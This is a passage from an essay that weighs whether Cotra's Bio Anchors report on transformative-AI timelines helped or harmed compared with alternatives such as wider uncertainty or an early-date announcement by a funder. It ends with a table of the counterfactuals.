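In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander imagines Cotra's model with the right growth rates. In 2020, it would have given roughly the dates that people forecast today and "surprised everyone with a revolutionary claim about the AI future". The actual report looks bad by comparison because it gave a late date using a method that could have given an early one, and it came from people who were better placed than almost anyone to announce the early date.

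Somebody could have written only part of this better report in 2020. Cotra's main source, unadjusted, would have given a date in the mid-2040s. That improvement of less than ten years would have had little effect on anyone who wasn't close to the threshold between fast and slow work. Estimates of faster rates came later. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that even for image classifiers the compute requirement had been halving every nine months rather than every 16 months.

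The right correction was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight. In 2023, a researcher who worked with the tournament's organisers reviewed Cotra's inputs and the superforecasters', chose a best guess for each, and got a 53% chance of TAI by 2050, close to Cotra's 47%. The researcher assumed faster algorithmic progress and slower spending growth than Cotra had, but kept her estimates of the compute requirement, which Kokotajlo considered the most important input.

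Alexander blames Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress for making her dates too late. The former CHAI researcher agrees that the dates were too late, but thinks the main reason was that she left out how much AI would speed up research before TAI arrived.

A fairer comparison is with a version of the report that expressed wider uncertainty, which Cotra could have written without data from the future. Even a modest chance of much faster algorithmic progress would have raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to about 24%. The median would have moved less, so most readers might have missed the change if they saw only a headline of "about 2045". Compared with that version, the report did avoidable harm, but mainly to people who looked up the probability for early dates and acted on it. Hardly anyone outside Open Philanthropy seems to have done that.

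ChatGPT came out shortly before Davidson published his revised model, so nobody could tell how much either one contributed to any change in grants or research in the months afterwards.

### If a prominent funder had announced early dates in 2020

Some critics seem to wish that someone with Open Philanthropy's standing had said in 2020 that AGI might well be ten years away. People could then have started safety research, training and regulation two or three years before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

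The people who expected AI soon feared that news of their early dates might draw others into building it, which is why the speakers at the confidential talk in 2018 demanded secrecy. The commenter who remembered the talk thinks this secrecy did a lot to shape what the foundation believed and what it signalled at the time. If the fear was justified, a late public date had an advantage that critics overlook, because people are less likely to rush to invest in something thirty years away.

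As a rough calculation, suppose that without an announcement, serious preparation would start at the beginning of 2023 and TAI would arrive at the beginning of 2032, leaving nine years to prepare. A believable announcement at the beginning of 2020 that made everybody start then would add three years. It would reduce the total time to prepare only if it also attracted enough money and talent to make TAI arrive more than three years sooner.

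That is a lot for one foundation to cause. Microsoft had already invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and the scaling-law papers gave every large company a reason to follow. The fear was more reasonable in 2018, before either had happened. On the other hand, researchers can learn more about dangerous systems when they have systems to study, so losing a year just before TAI might do more harm than gaining one in 2020 would do good. Even so, earlier preparation looks like the larger effect, provided people believed the announcement.

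Without the report, funders might well not have announced an earlier date for AGI. In 2020 most people, including most researchers, thought AGI was a long way off, and a funder who disagreed would have had little evidence to show them except GPT-3. Announcing a specific date would also have put the funder's reputation at risk. Even Yudkowsky, the harshest critic of the 2050 date, is wary of that risk and doesn't want funders to announce 2030 instead. He recalls shaking his head at the title of *AI 2027* because he thought it gave up credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo answered that his group would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained, and others on the project pointed out that the scenario was never a confident prediction.

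Yudkowsky thinks only ChatGPT got people to take the danger seriously, which implies that no announcement would have worked. If he is right, the report's main claimed benefit was small, because readers who came to expect TAI this century during 2020–2022 would have done so a little later anyway, when they could try a chatbot themselves.

But this would also remove most of the harm. If nobody was going to listen to an urgent warning before ChatGPT, a late date published in September 2020 can't have distracted many people from one over the next 26 months. Yudkowsky's accusation would then have to be about the period after ChatGPT, and he does say that the foundation's influence was strongly negative from that point on. By then, however, Cotra had already moved her median to 2040, and Davidson's estimate of 2043 followed within weeks. The foundation may still have done harm after 2022, but 2050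 was no longer its latest estimate.

His claim is probably too strong. Epoch AI, Kokotajlo's forecasts and Heim's writing on compute all date from before ChatGPT, so a few people, mostly inside the field, were already listening. The report could still have helped or harmed their thinking, though it probably did neither for the general public.

| What would have happened without the report as written | Verdict on the report | Evidence that would establish the comparison |
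|---|---|---|
| Readers keep the outside world's views | Helpful: about 8 years closer than machine learning researchers' date, and 40 years closer than the model gives with the superforecasters' inputs | People who held such views in 2020 and say the report changed their minds |
| Readers keep the earlier dates held in Oxford and around Open Philanthropy | Harmful: about 16 years later than the middle of Ord's list | Written forecasts by the same people from before and after September 2020 |
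| Open Philanthropy says "I don't know" | Nearly neutral for the foundation; somewhat harmful for readers who relied on the median | Internal documents showing what probability the staff would have planned with; readers who cite 2050 as a reason for a decision |
| The same report appears with better numbers or wider uncertainty | Harmful: slightly if Cotra could use only the evidence of 2020, badly if she had today's | Drafts and reviewers' comments showing whether anyone proposed faster rates or a range, and why she didn't use them |
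| A prominent funder announces early dates in 2020 | Harmful, if people would have believed the funder and prepared more than they sped up AI | Where people and money went after later public warnings, such as *AI 2027*: into safety work or into building AI |
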